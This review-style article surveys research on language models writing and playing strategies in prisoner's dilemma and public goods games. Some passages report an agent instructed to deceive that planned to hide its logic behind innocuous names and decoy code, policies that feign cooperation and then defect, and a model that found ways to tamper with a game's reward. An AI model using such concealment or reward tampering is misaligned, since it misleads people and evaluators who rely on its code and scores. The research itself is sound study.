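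In both versions, despite their different selection rules, the programs that defect most consistently have an advantage in large groups. Claude's exploitative programs defected almost constantly in the February version, and Willis and colleagues attribute their success to this. In the revision, GPT's selfish programs defected most often, and the researchers say this is why stronger selection favours them in the collective risk game. Which company's model leads could change again with the next release.

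### Group selection

Willis and colleagues attribute the better outcomes in small groups partly to group selection, in which groups of cooperators outperform other groups and so supply more of the next generation's choices. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes the same mechanism in human societies, along with individuals' tendency to copy people with high payoffs.

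Group selection works only if groups differ. If half the population is collective, 31% of random groups of 4 have at least three collective members, and 6% are entirely collective. In random groups of 64, fewer than one in 10,000 are at least three quarters collective. Large groups therefore have nearly the same mix of members, so no group's success can offset the advantage that defectors have within each group.

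Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* by keeping the group size fixed and changing the population size. In their game, six players each hold 40 units and can pay into a shared fund over ten rounds. If the fund misses a target of 120, all players may lose what they kept. Everyone in a group faces the same risk, so a player who pays in less than the others always has a higher expected payoff than they do, unless the loss is certain. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation therefore favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30, with groups drawn at random, it favoured a model that paid exactly its fair share when the risk of loss was moderate or high. Players using that model did better because their groups reached the target more often.

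The larger population helped cooperation in this experiment, whereas larger groups hurt it in the study by Willis and colleagues. The findings are compatible because group selection depends on how many groups there are and how much they differ. Huynh and colleagues caution that changing the population size also changes how chance affects which model takes over.

### Why pairs cooperate and large groups do not

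Both lines of research used GPT-5.4 Mini. When it wrote strategies for two players under the default prompt, the aggressive ones won 2% of runs that started from equal shares. When it wrote strategies for groups, the selfish ones took over most of the population in two of three games with 64 players. The choice of models therefore can't be the only cause of the conflicting results. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the selection mechanism or the scale explains the conflict.

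One difference is that retaliation in a group also hurts the members who cooperated. Suppose half of all players always defect and the other half are strict: they cooperate in the first round and continue only as long as everyone has cooperated. Over 20 rounds, with opponents drawn at random, the average totals are:

| | Strict cooperator | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2 players | 39.5 | 22.0 |
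| Public goods game, 4 players | 22.6 | 20.8 |
| Public goods game, 64 players | 20.0 | 21.0 |

A strict cooperator finds itself in a fully cooperative group half the time in pairs, one time in eight in groups of 4, and practically never in groups of 64. In groups that large, its threat to defect is worthless, and it only loses by cooperating in the first round. Being more tolerant doesn't help it compete. If the cooperators in groups of 4 continue as long as half the group cooperates, they average 26.2, while the defectors average 31.4.

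In the February version, exploitative strategies took over nearly every run with large groups, even though players could see who had defected. Players are anonymous in the revised study, which could make this worse, but knowing who defected helps little when the only possible response affects everyone equally. It might matter more in a game where players can exclude or fine individuals.

The private incentive to contribute is also weaker in large groups. In the example above, a multiplier of 32 would make the incentive as strong in a group of 64 as in a group of 4. The defectors' lead would shrink from 0.97 to 0.5 units but not disappear, because strict cooperation would still collapse after the first round. For these simple strategies, the loss of targeted retaliation therefore matters more than the weaker incentive. Nobody has run this comparison with the more varied strategies that language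 models write.

The selection rule is a less likely cause. Willis and colleagues used the same rule, programs and population of 512 for both group sizes, yet welfare in the public goods game fell from 65% in groups of 4 to 4% in groups of 64. The larger population does not explain why selfishness wins either. With GPT-4o's default payoffs, aggression would spread in a very large population only if more than about 76% of players were already aggressive, so a population that started two thirds aggressive would almost always become cooperative. With the same starting share, populations of 12 became aggressive in 66% of runs.

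The starting mix matters somewhat more. Aggression starts with a third of the players in the two-player studies, while selfishness starts with half in the group study, because two of the three attitudes in the two-player studies are cooperative in practice. But even if six of the 12 players were aggressive at the start, the formula for the Moran process would give aggression only a 39% chance of taking over with GPT-4o's default payoffs and 5% with Claude 4.6's, compared with 50% without selection.

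## Strategies rewritten in response to opponents

None of the opponents in these tournaments and simulations had seen the strategies they faced. A program with a serious weakness can do well under these conditions, as Danny Champion's did in 1980. Several research groups have therefore let models study an opponent's program or its results and then write a new program in response.

### Predicting what a program will do

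A model must understand a program's code before it can use that code to exploit the program or cooperate with it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this understanding in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), using 239 programs from the Axelrod library. They showed a model each program's source code and asked whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the program to get the right answer.

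A class name such as "TitForTat" reveals a lot about the strategy, so the researchers also tested a masked version of the code without comments or real class names, and an obfuscated version in which nearly every name was a meaningless string. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the models.

| | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
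| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The better models lost only a few points when the names were removed, so they seem to follow the logic of the code and don't merely recognise famous strategies. With 239 programs, each score has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the order of the top models is uncertain. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

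A score of 88% is hard to judge because the paper's overview of the programs doesn't say what share are cooperative, and a model that always answered yes would be right about all of those. Models also did worse on the 85 programs that make random choices, but some of those errors may come from chance in the test. A program that defects 10% of the time still cooperates in all ten rounds in 35% of matches, so its label could change from one run to the next.

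The question also covers only one kind of opponent. The answer is yes for always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger, although an opponent can freely exploit only the first. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model can find a program's weaknesses.

### Matches between agents that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents play ten matches of ten rounds each. All the agents ran on Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Before each match, an agent saw its opponent's program from the previous match and the record of all earlier matches. The agent wrote a plan in words and turned it into a Python function. The function received the opponent's current code as an input, so it could also search that code during play.

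Each agent had one of three objectives:

- A payoff maximiser tries to raise its own score and to defend it.
- A cooperative agent also wants a high score, but in the most cooperative way available. It doesn't deceive or harm its opponent, though it may defend itself.
- A deceptive agent may mislead its opponent when this pays, including through the logic or presentation of its code.

The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a small grid that always holds one red and one blue coin. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour. If both take whichever coin is nearer, about half the coins each player takes will be the wrong colour, and on average their gains and losses cancel out. The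 Coin Game requires models to work out where to move, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they can reproduce tit for tat from their training data.

All three types generally earned the most when they played a cooperative agent. Payoff maximisers and deceptive agents both exploited cooperative agents. The researchers call this exploitation moderate but show the payoffs only in plots. Deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents in either game. Payoff maximisers did best in the Coin Game, while the results in the prisoner's dilemma varied by pairing.

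The researchers also asked GPT-4o to judge how each new program related to the opponent's previous one. It found a clear link in all but 9.9% of cases. Cooperative agents mostly wrote countermeasures and sometimes copied their opponents. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints, programs designed mainly to mislead.

Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match, when the agents had no earlier program to study. After that, the agents mainly adapted their programs between matches. The programs became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, where they moved towards variants of tit for tat, but mostly became more complex in the Coin Game.

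To see which objective would spread, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to model a population in which types with above-average payoffs become more common. Payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive population were each stable. They describe such outcomes as approximate program equilibria. In a true program equilibrium, no player can gain by submitting any other program. Their calculation compares only three objectives, so it can't rule out that a fourth kind of program would do better.

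### A deceptive plan and the program it produced

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner publish one deceptive agent's plan and code in full. In the ninth match of a Coin Game series, the agent noticed that its opponent chose moves by a fixed rule. It planned to predict the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves and pick the move with the best result. It also instructed the developer (the same model in the coding step) to hide the prediction behind harmless-sounding names, a decoy function and a misleading comment.

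The paper presents the result as a program that looks one step ahead, but the look-ahead has no effect in the published code. The function that predicts the opponent's reply doesn't use the agent's own candidate move, so the prediction is the same for every candidate and can't change the choice. The program takes the opponent's coin if that coin is one step away. Otherwise it takes its own coin if that is one step away, and if neither is, it makes the first move on its list. The published code also lacks the decoy function and the misleading comment. The coding prompt forbade comments, which explains the missing comment.

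GPT-4o saw the written plans as well as the code when it classified programs, so an "exploitation attempt" or a "feint" may exist mainly in the plan. Payoffs are better evidence of exploitation. Researchers could play the program against the same opponent and compare its score with a simple coin collector's.

### How readable code helps and hurts cooperation

If players can read each other's programs, cooperation can be stable even in a single round. Suppose a program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 3 each. A player who submits anything else meets a defector and earns at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. But changing a single character in one of the programs ends the cooperation.

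Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 for programs that cooperate with similar code as well as identical code. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated in 305 of 306 cases. This is weak evidence that comparing code made them cooperate, because both programs in every match came from the same prompt, which also suggested a cooperative start and tit for tat as a fallback. Two tit-for-tat programs that started by cooperating would have cooperated in every round without reading each other's code.

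The same prompt suggested counting how often the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's code. A program that relies on this count is easy to exploit, because a defector can repeat "COOPERATE" a hundred times in text that never affects its moves. Revealing code is also risky for an honest program, since an opponent that reads Champion's 60% rule can work out exactly how many defections it will tolerate.

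*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studied strategies written in plain language. One player reads the other's strategy and then either shares a sum equally or keeps all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 applied the strategies. The table shows three of the nine strategies in the tournament, each of which also played against a copy of itself.

| Strategy | Shares received, out of 9 | Final place |
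|---|---|---|
| Share only with those who would share with this strategy | 8 | 1st |
| Always share | 5 | 8th |
| Always take | 1 | 9th |

Three conditional strategies kept the money when they met the unconditional sharer, although two of them shared with every other strategy except the one that always takes. Sharing unconditionally therefore cost the sharer income. Glass calculates that, for a sum of 60, receiving a share is worth about five times what giving one costs. This gives strategies a strong incentive to make their cooperation easy to recognise, and a misreading can be expensive.

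Reading an opponent's code used to be the main obstacle. Glass recounts that an open tournament in 2013 gave programs each other's source code, and that the top three ignored it and played randomly. The prediction test suggests that models can now read ordinary strategies fairly well, but it doesn't include code written to mislead them.

### Cooperation that later turns into exploitation

In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, presented at ICLR 2026, five models refine Python policies against a "Hall of Fame" of earlier winners. After each tournament, a model analyses how its policies did, writes improved versions and enters them in the next one. Past winners remain useful opponents because a policy tuned only to beat the latest rival may lose to an older one.

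The models found cooperative policies that outperformed standard strategies based on reciprocity. They also wrote deceptive policies that first pose as cooperators, then induce the opponent to cooperate, and finally defect to collect the gains. Both findings depend on which policies are in the Hall of Fame. A deceptive policy succeeds only if some opponents are slow to retaliate, and a cooperative one may be robust only against the kinds of exploitation that earlier winners tried.

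Champion's program is vulnerable to delayed exploitation because of its 60% rule. An opponent can cooperate for the first 600 rounds of a 1,000-round match, then defect in the last 400 without provoking retaliation. This plan earns 3,800 points against Champion's program. Against tit for tat it earns only 2,204, less than the 3,000 the opponent would earn by cooperating throughout.

An average cooperation rate can hide this behaviour. Suppose a program defects in this way against 2 of its 20 opponents and cooperates fully with the other 18. Its average cooperation rate is 96%, higher than the 92.2% that tit for tat achieved in the rerun of Axelrod's second tournament, but the two opponents each score 1,200 points less than they would have under mutual cooperation.

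Short tests also fail, because they end long before such a program first defects. The ten-round prediction test would label it cooperative, and the seven-round fingerprint would not record any defection. A longer match helps only if the opponent triggers the change. If a program starts to defect after its opponent has cooperated 20 times in a row, an opponent that chooses each move by tossing a coin would trigger the defection in only about one in 2,000 matches of 1,000 rounds.

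This problem is easier to investigate in a written strategy than in a human player. Researchers can look in the code for rules that depend on the round number or on long runs of cooperation. They can also give the program an invented record of several hundred cooperative rounds and see what it does next. In actual matches, they can plot cooperation by round separately for each opponent. Defecting in a known last round gains only 2 points over mutual cooperation, so the size of the opponent's loss helps distinguish ordinary endgame play from a long phase of exploitation.

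### Policies for a group of copies

In more complex games, models have so far mostly refined programs that play with copies of themselves. In Cleanup, for example, ten agents collect apples worth 1 point each. The apples grow back only while a nearby river is clean enough. An agent loses 1 point each time it cleans the river, but everyone benefits from the cleaning.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had models write a program for this game and revise it three times. When Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the average reward between revisions, its groups earned 1.79 points per step in total. When it also saw measures such as equality, they earned 2.75. Individual runs ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 in the first case and from 1.44 to 3.49 in the second, so the results overlapped. Gallego attributes the difference to the additional measures helping the model tell whether a low reward means too little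 cleaning or too much.

For a follow-up study, Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, let Claude Opus 4.6 redesign the prompts, feedback and helper code around the model that writes the programs. Some runs aimed for the highest group total, and others for the best result for the worst-off agent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the program writer, the average results were:

| Aim | Group total per step | Equality (1 = fully equal) | Worst-off agent, total over 1,000 steps |
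|---|---|---|---|
| Highest group total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

The first aim led to fixed roles, in which some agents cleaned all the time and lost points while others collected apples. Under the second aim, agents took turns at cleaning, which made the outcome almost equal and reduced the group's total by only 1%.

All ten agents run the same program, so none has written its own to take advantage of the cleaners. Gallego says the cooperation comes from joint optimisation and is not an equilibrium between self-interested agents. Replacing one agent's program with one that only collects apples would be a first test of exploitability.

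A search can also exploit the test instead of the other players. When Gallego instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the system, it found five ways for a program to tamper with the game. Some raised the reward by a factor of up to 59 while improving the measures of social welfare. Gallego found no such tampering in the ordinary runs.

### How close a search comes to the best reply

If a model writes a program that exploits a strategy, anyone can rerun the match and confirm the weakness. If the model fails to find such a program, the strategy may be safe, or the search may have been too weak. The highest payoff the model finds is only a lower limit on what the best possible opponent against that strategy could earn.

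Several projects use models to search for best replies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a method in which a model repeatedly revises a program in response to the opponent's code. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a program to beat the current mix of opponents, added the program to the mix, and repeated this 20 times. They tested the results in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum and therefore not a social dilemma.

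Hennes and colleagues estimated exploitability by playing the strategies against 43 bots written by people and taking the worst result. With a single attempt at each program, the final mix of strategies lost 66.7 points to the most damaging bot. When an evolutionary search refined each program, the final mix lost 25.2 points, although this figure varied widely between runs. Both figures are lower limits on the true exploitability. For example, a program that plays a fixed but irregular sequence might lose little to bots that look for patterns, but an opponent who had read its code could win all 1,000 rounds.

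In small games, researchers can calculate the best reply exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does so for programs that play Leduc poker, a game with six cards. The average gain from a best reply was 0.91 with the most robust combination of components. It rose to 1.21 when the researchers added a component from the same search that estimates hidden information. The search had not aimed for low exploitability, and only the exact calculation could measure the programs' full exploitability.

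The ten-round prisoner's dilemma is also small enough to search exhaustively. If a program makes no random choices and ignores its opponent's code, the opponent has only 1,024 possible sequences of moves against it, and a computer can try them all. The best sequence earns 32 points against tit for tat and 50 against always cooperate. An agent that reads the code of always cooperate and earns 30 has therefore earned 20 points less than it could have. That would suggest a poor search if the agent's objective was to maximise its payoff, but a cooperative agent might have given up those points on purpose.

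A match of 1,000 rounds has far too many possible sequences of moves to try, but many programs use only a small part of the history. Champion's program depends on the round number, the opponent's last move and how often the opponent has cooperated. These have about a million combinations, so a computer can find the best reply by working backwards from the last round.

This method fails for programs that inspect their opponent's code, because the outcome depends on how the opponent's program is written, and there is no finite list of programs to try. Researchers must then rely on a search. They could test it by planting known weaknesses, such as Champion's 60% rule, in otherwise sound programs and counting how many the model finds. If the model finds nearly all of them but fails to exploit a new strategy, that is some evidence that the strategy has no similar weaknesses.

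## Written strategies compared with models choosing each move

A model that writes its strategy as a program might behave differently if it chose each move itself. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same game and instructions twice, asking first for a program and then for moves. No published study appears to have done this for a social dilemma, so the evidence is indirect.

The closest case comes from rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium is to pick all three options equally often at random. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) describes a model that couldn't play this way when it chose its own moves, but wrote a program that did when told to make its choice in code. The model is at least two years old, but the same gap could affect social dilemmas. A model choosing each move may not be able to cooperate exactly 70% of the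 time after a particular history, which a program can do easily.

Economists have compared the two methods in people. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) cites evidence that, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the strategies people choose in advance resemble those that researchers infer from their live play. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) found no significant difference in cooperation between the methods when players moved one after another (p = 0.236), although the experiment could have missed a real difference. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) points out that choosing in advance can distort behaviour, and that live play often reveals only part of a player's strategy.

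These findings may not carry over to language models. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small open models in repeated games, and all five cooperated at different rates from people. A model also doesn't have a single strategy, since it writes a different program each time. Suppose half of a model's programs always cooperate and half always defect, while the same model, when choosing each move itself, cooperates at random half the time. The average cooperation rate is 50% in both cases, but in a long match against tit for tat, the programs average 2 points per round and the model choosing each move averages 2.25. A good test would therefore compare whole matches as well as average cooperation rates.

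### Why live play may differ

A model that chooses each move can change its approach during a match. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found cases where GPT-4o's reasoning identified one action as better whatever the others did, but the model then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A written strategy can also include randomness, but a reader can see it in the code.

A live model also has to read the record of past moves correctly in every round. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested this by asking three early models about the rules, past moves and running totals. The models answered most types of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time, but only after the researchers added the totals to the prompt, because Llama 2 had trouble adding up the points.

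The number of past rounds a model sees may matter even if it reads the record correctly. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer memory makes models less willing to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues found little difference between showing models the last two, three or four rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but this range is too narrow to contradict *The Memory Curse*.

A mistake in a strategy's code recurs whenever the same situation arises, while a model that chooses each move may make a mistake in one round and not repeat it in the next.

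### Comparing live play with known strategies

Researchers can't read the strategy of a model that chooses each move, so they often describe its play in terms of known strategies. Fontana and colleagues recorded models playing 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They used a statistical method that scores strategies such as tit for tat and grim trigger from 0 to 1 by how well each explains the recorded moves.

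*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament in which researchers entered models against 240 classical strategies. The models saw the full history before each move. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and the researchers repeated each pairing 20 times. They conclude that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies and were nice, quick to retaliate and generous.

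The same paper tests how models and people respond when an opponent changes strategy mid-match. In the results table, models took 3.7 rounds to adjust and people took 5.4. But there were only ten human participants, and the table contradicts the introduction, which describes models as slower to adapt than people. The payoffs are also hard to believe. Under the stated rules, a player who cooperates in a share *a* of rounds can average at most 5 − 2*a* points per round. Models that cooperated 81.4% of the time against fixed opponents could therefore average at most 3.37, but the table gives 4.25. Unless the cooperation rate and the payoff cover different rounds, at least one of them must be wrong.

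Affonso provides much more data, with 25 models from seven developers playing 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this in advance. The prompts used neutral letters instead of "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. One figure labels these as rates for the prisoner's dilemma, but the methods section describes them as averages over ten cooperation games, including public goods games.

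| | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% | 2% | 1% |

Affonso likens Claude Opus 4.6 to tit for tat and the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger, because Gemini cooperated less often after a defection. But the two strategies act differently only after an opponent defects and then cooperates again, and the rates of cooperation after cooperation and after defection don't isolate that case. Gemini 3 Pro's lower rate after cooperation could come from continuing to punish an earlier defection, but its defection in the last round also contributes. Against an opponent who always cooperates, a player who defects only in round 10 cooperates after eight of the opponent's nine earlier moves,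 or 89%.

Claude often cooperated in the last round, when the opponent could no longer punish a defection. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not have reasoned backwards from the end. The behavior may also have a similar alternative explanation, because a player close to tit for tat would cooperate in the last round if its opponent had just cooperated. Given Claude's rates in the table, the 57% would follow if opponents had cooperated in about 59% of ninth rounds.

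Affonso also compared the texts that models wrote while choosing their moves. A program converted 41,520 of these texts into 384-dimensional vectors based on their words. Nine fixed strategies were included for comparison. Anthropic's models formed a tight cluster, while OpenAI's were scattered. The comparison also produced a tree, with all the language models in one branch and the fixed strategies in another.

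This map shows similarities in wording, not in moves. A model that played exactly like tit for tat could be far from it on the map if it explained its moves in different words. The behavioural fingerprints of written strategies avoid this problem because they contain only cooperation rates.

### Where the two kinds of evidence overlap

Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both Affonso's study and the revised group study. In live play, where the prompt didn't ask for any particular attitude, it cooperated about 39% to 40% of the time. Willis and colleagues found that in the public goods game, its collective programs cooperated 68% of the time on average and its selfish ones 8%. The live rate falls between these two, but the range is so wide that this is weak evidence about whether the programs predict live play.

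Behaviour in the last round is a more informative comparison. The Gemini 3 models in Affonso's study cooperated until late in the game and then defected in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's collective programs also showed this pattern strongly in two of the three group games. Claude Haiku 4.5's programs did not, and frontier Claude models often cooperated in the last round of live play. Each developer's models may therefore have habits that appear in both written strategies and live play. But the two kinds of test used different models from the same families, and different games.

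The two-player studies are better suited to this comparison because Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote programs for the prisoner's dilemma in Zúñiga Bolívar's May study and played live in Affonso's. The published averages aren't comparable, however, because the opponents, match lengths and instructions differed. Researchers could instead run the existing programs against the same fixed opponents the live models faced, for the same ten rounds.

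A new experiment could adapt the exhaustive test to live play. A five-round prisoner's dilemma has only 341 possible histories of both players' moves before a decision, so asking a model to choose a move 30 times for each history would take 10,230 queries. Researchers could then give the same model the same instructions, ask it to write programs, and test those programs on the same histories. The comparison would show whether and where the two kinds of play differ. It would miss changes in play that depend on the model's own earlier reasoning, so the researchers would also need to run complete live matches.

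### How wording changes live choices

The results of any such test would depend heavily on the prompt. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a persona describing the strategic character to adopt, then had pairs of matched agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. When they presented the same persona in a descriptive format instead of a plain one, GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0%.

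They also varied the format of the move history and the framing of the game, which had a standard, a moral and a risk version. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. Each version had 30 runs.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Game framing | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
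| History format | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

The effect of the persona's format depended on the opponent. For GPT-5.2, switching from the plain format to the descriptive one changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies, but by 75 points when two agents with the same persona played each other, probably because each agent's defections provoked more defections from the other. For DeepSeek, the effect was smaller when its agents played each other.

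How serious this is depends on whether the plain and descriptive personas mean the same thing. Ye and colleagues treat them as equivalent, but a longer description may emphasise parts of a character that a short one does not. If so, part of the change would be a reasonable response to a different instruction.

Results for the same model can also conflict between studies. *The Memory Curse* lists Llama 3.3 70B among the models that cooperated most consistently. In Affonso's study, the model cooperated after only 14% of an opponent's cooperative moves and 22% of defections. The set-ups differed, and neither result alone establishes how the model plays in general.

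Prompt style also affects written strategies, but once a program exists, its behaviour no longer depends on the wording of the history or the description of the opponent. A model that chooses each move receives new text every round, some of which may come from a platform or another agent that its user doesn't control.

### Live agents that communicate or make agreements

Tewolde and colleagues tested live models with ways of supporting cooperation that the written-strategy studies leave out. Six models played four social dilemmas with two or three players, under instructions to maximise their own points. In single-round games without any such support, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected. The researchers then tried four changes:

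- Repetition lets the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round.
- Reputation changes the partners each round but shows each player's past behaviour.
- Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party, whose complete plan they know in advance.
- Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The scores below run from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the more successful models spread.

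| | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them before play, which a program that only maps past moves to the next move can't do. But the mediator's plan is a strategy fixed in advance, so the result also shows that live agents can benefit from committing to one. Selection raised cooperation here, as it usually did in the two-player simulations with written strategies. The study didn't include large groups, where written strategies did worst.

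*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studies a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins. Each player has private information that affects how much the coins are worth to them, so a player may gain from sharing that information or from misleading the other.

### Which agents each method suits

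Willis and colleagues expect AI assistants to act too quickly for users to approve each decision. A written strategy suits users who instead approve a policy once. But when the researchers simulate users imitating one another, they assume that people don't know which strategy their assistant runs. If users approve only a word such as "selfish" and never see the program, the developer gets most of the benefit of inspecting it.

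Live play is the better test for agents that reason during the interaction, negotiate, or respond to unexpected events. But its results may not last, because further training can change how a model plays. When Piche and colleagues trained several open models with standard reinforcement learning, the models learned to maximise their own reward and became greedy in all three games tested. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, when it ran with little reasoning.

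This kind of training can also measure how exploitable a live agent is. The researchers kept one agent fixed and trained another against it to see how much the second could gain. An agent trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes the other player's gains and losses into account, resisted exploitation and led its opponent towards cooperation. But like other searches for a best reply, this training gives only a lower limit on what the best possible opponent could gain.
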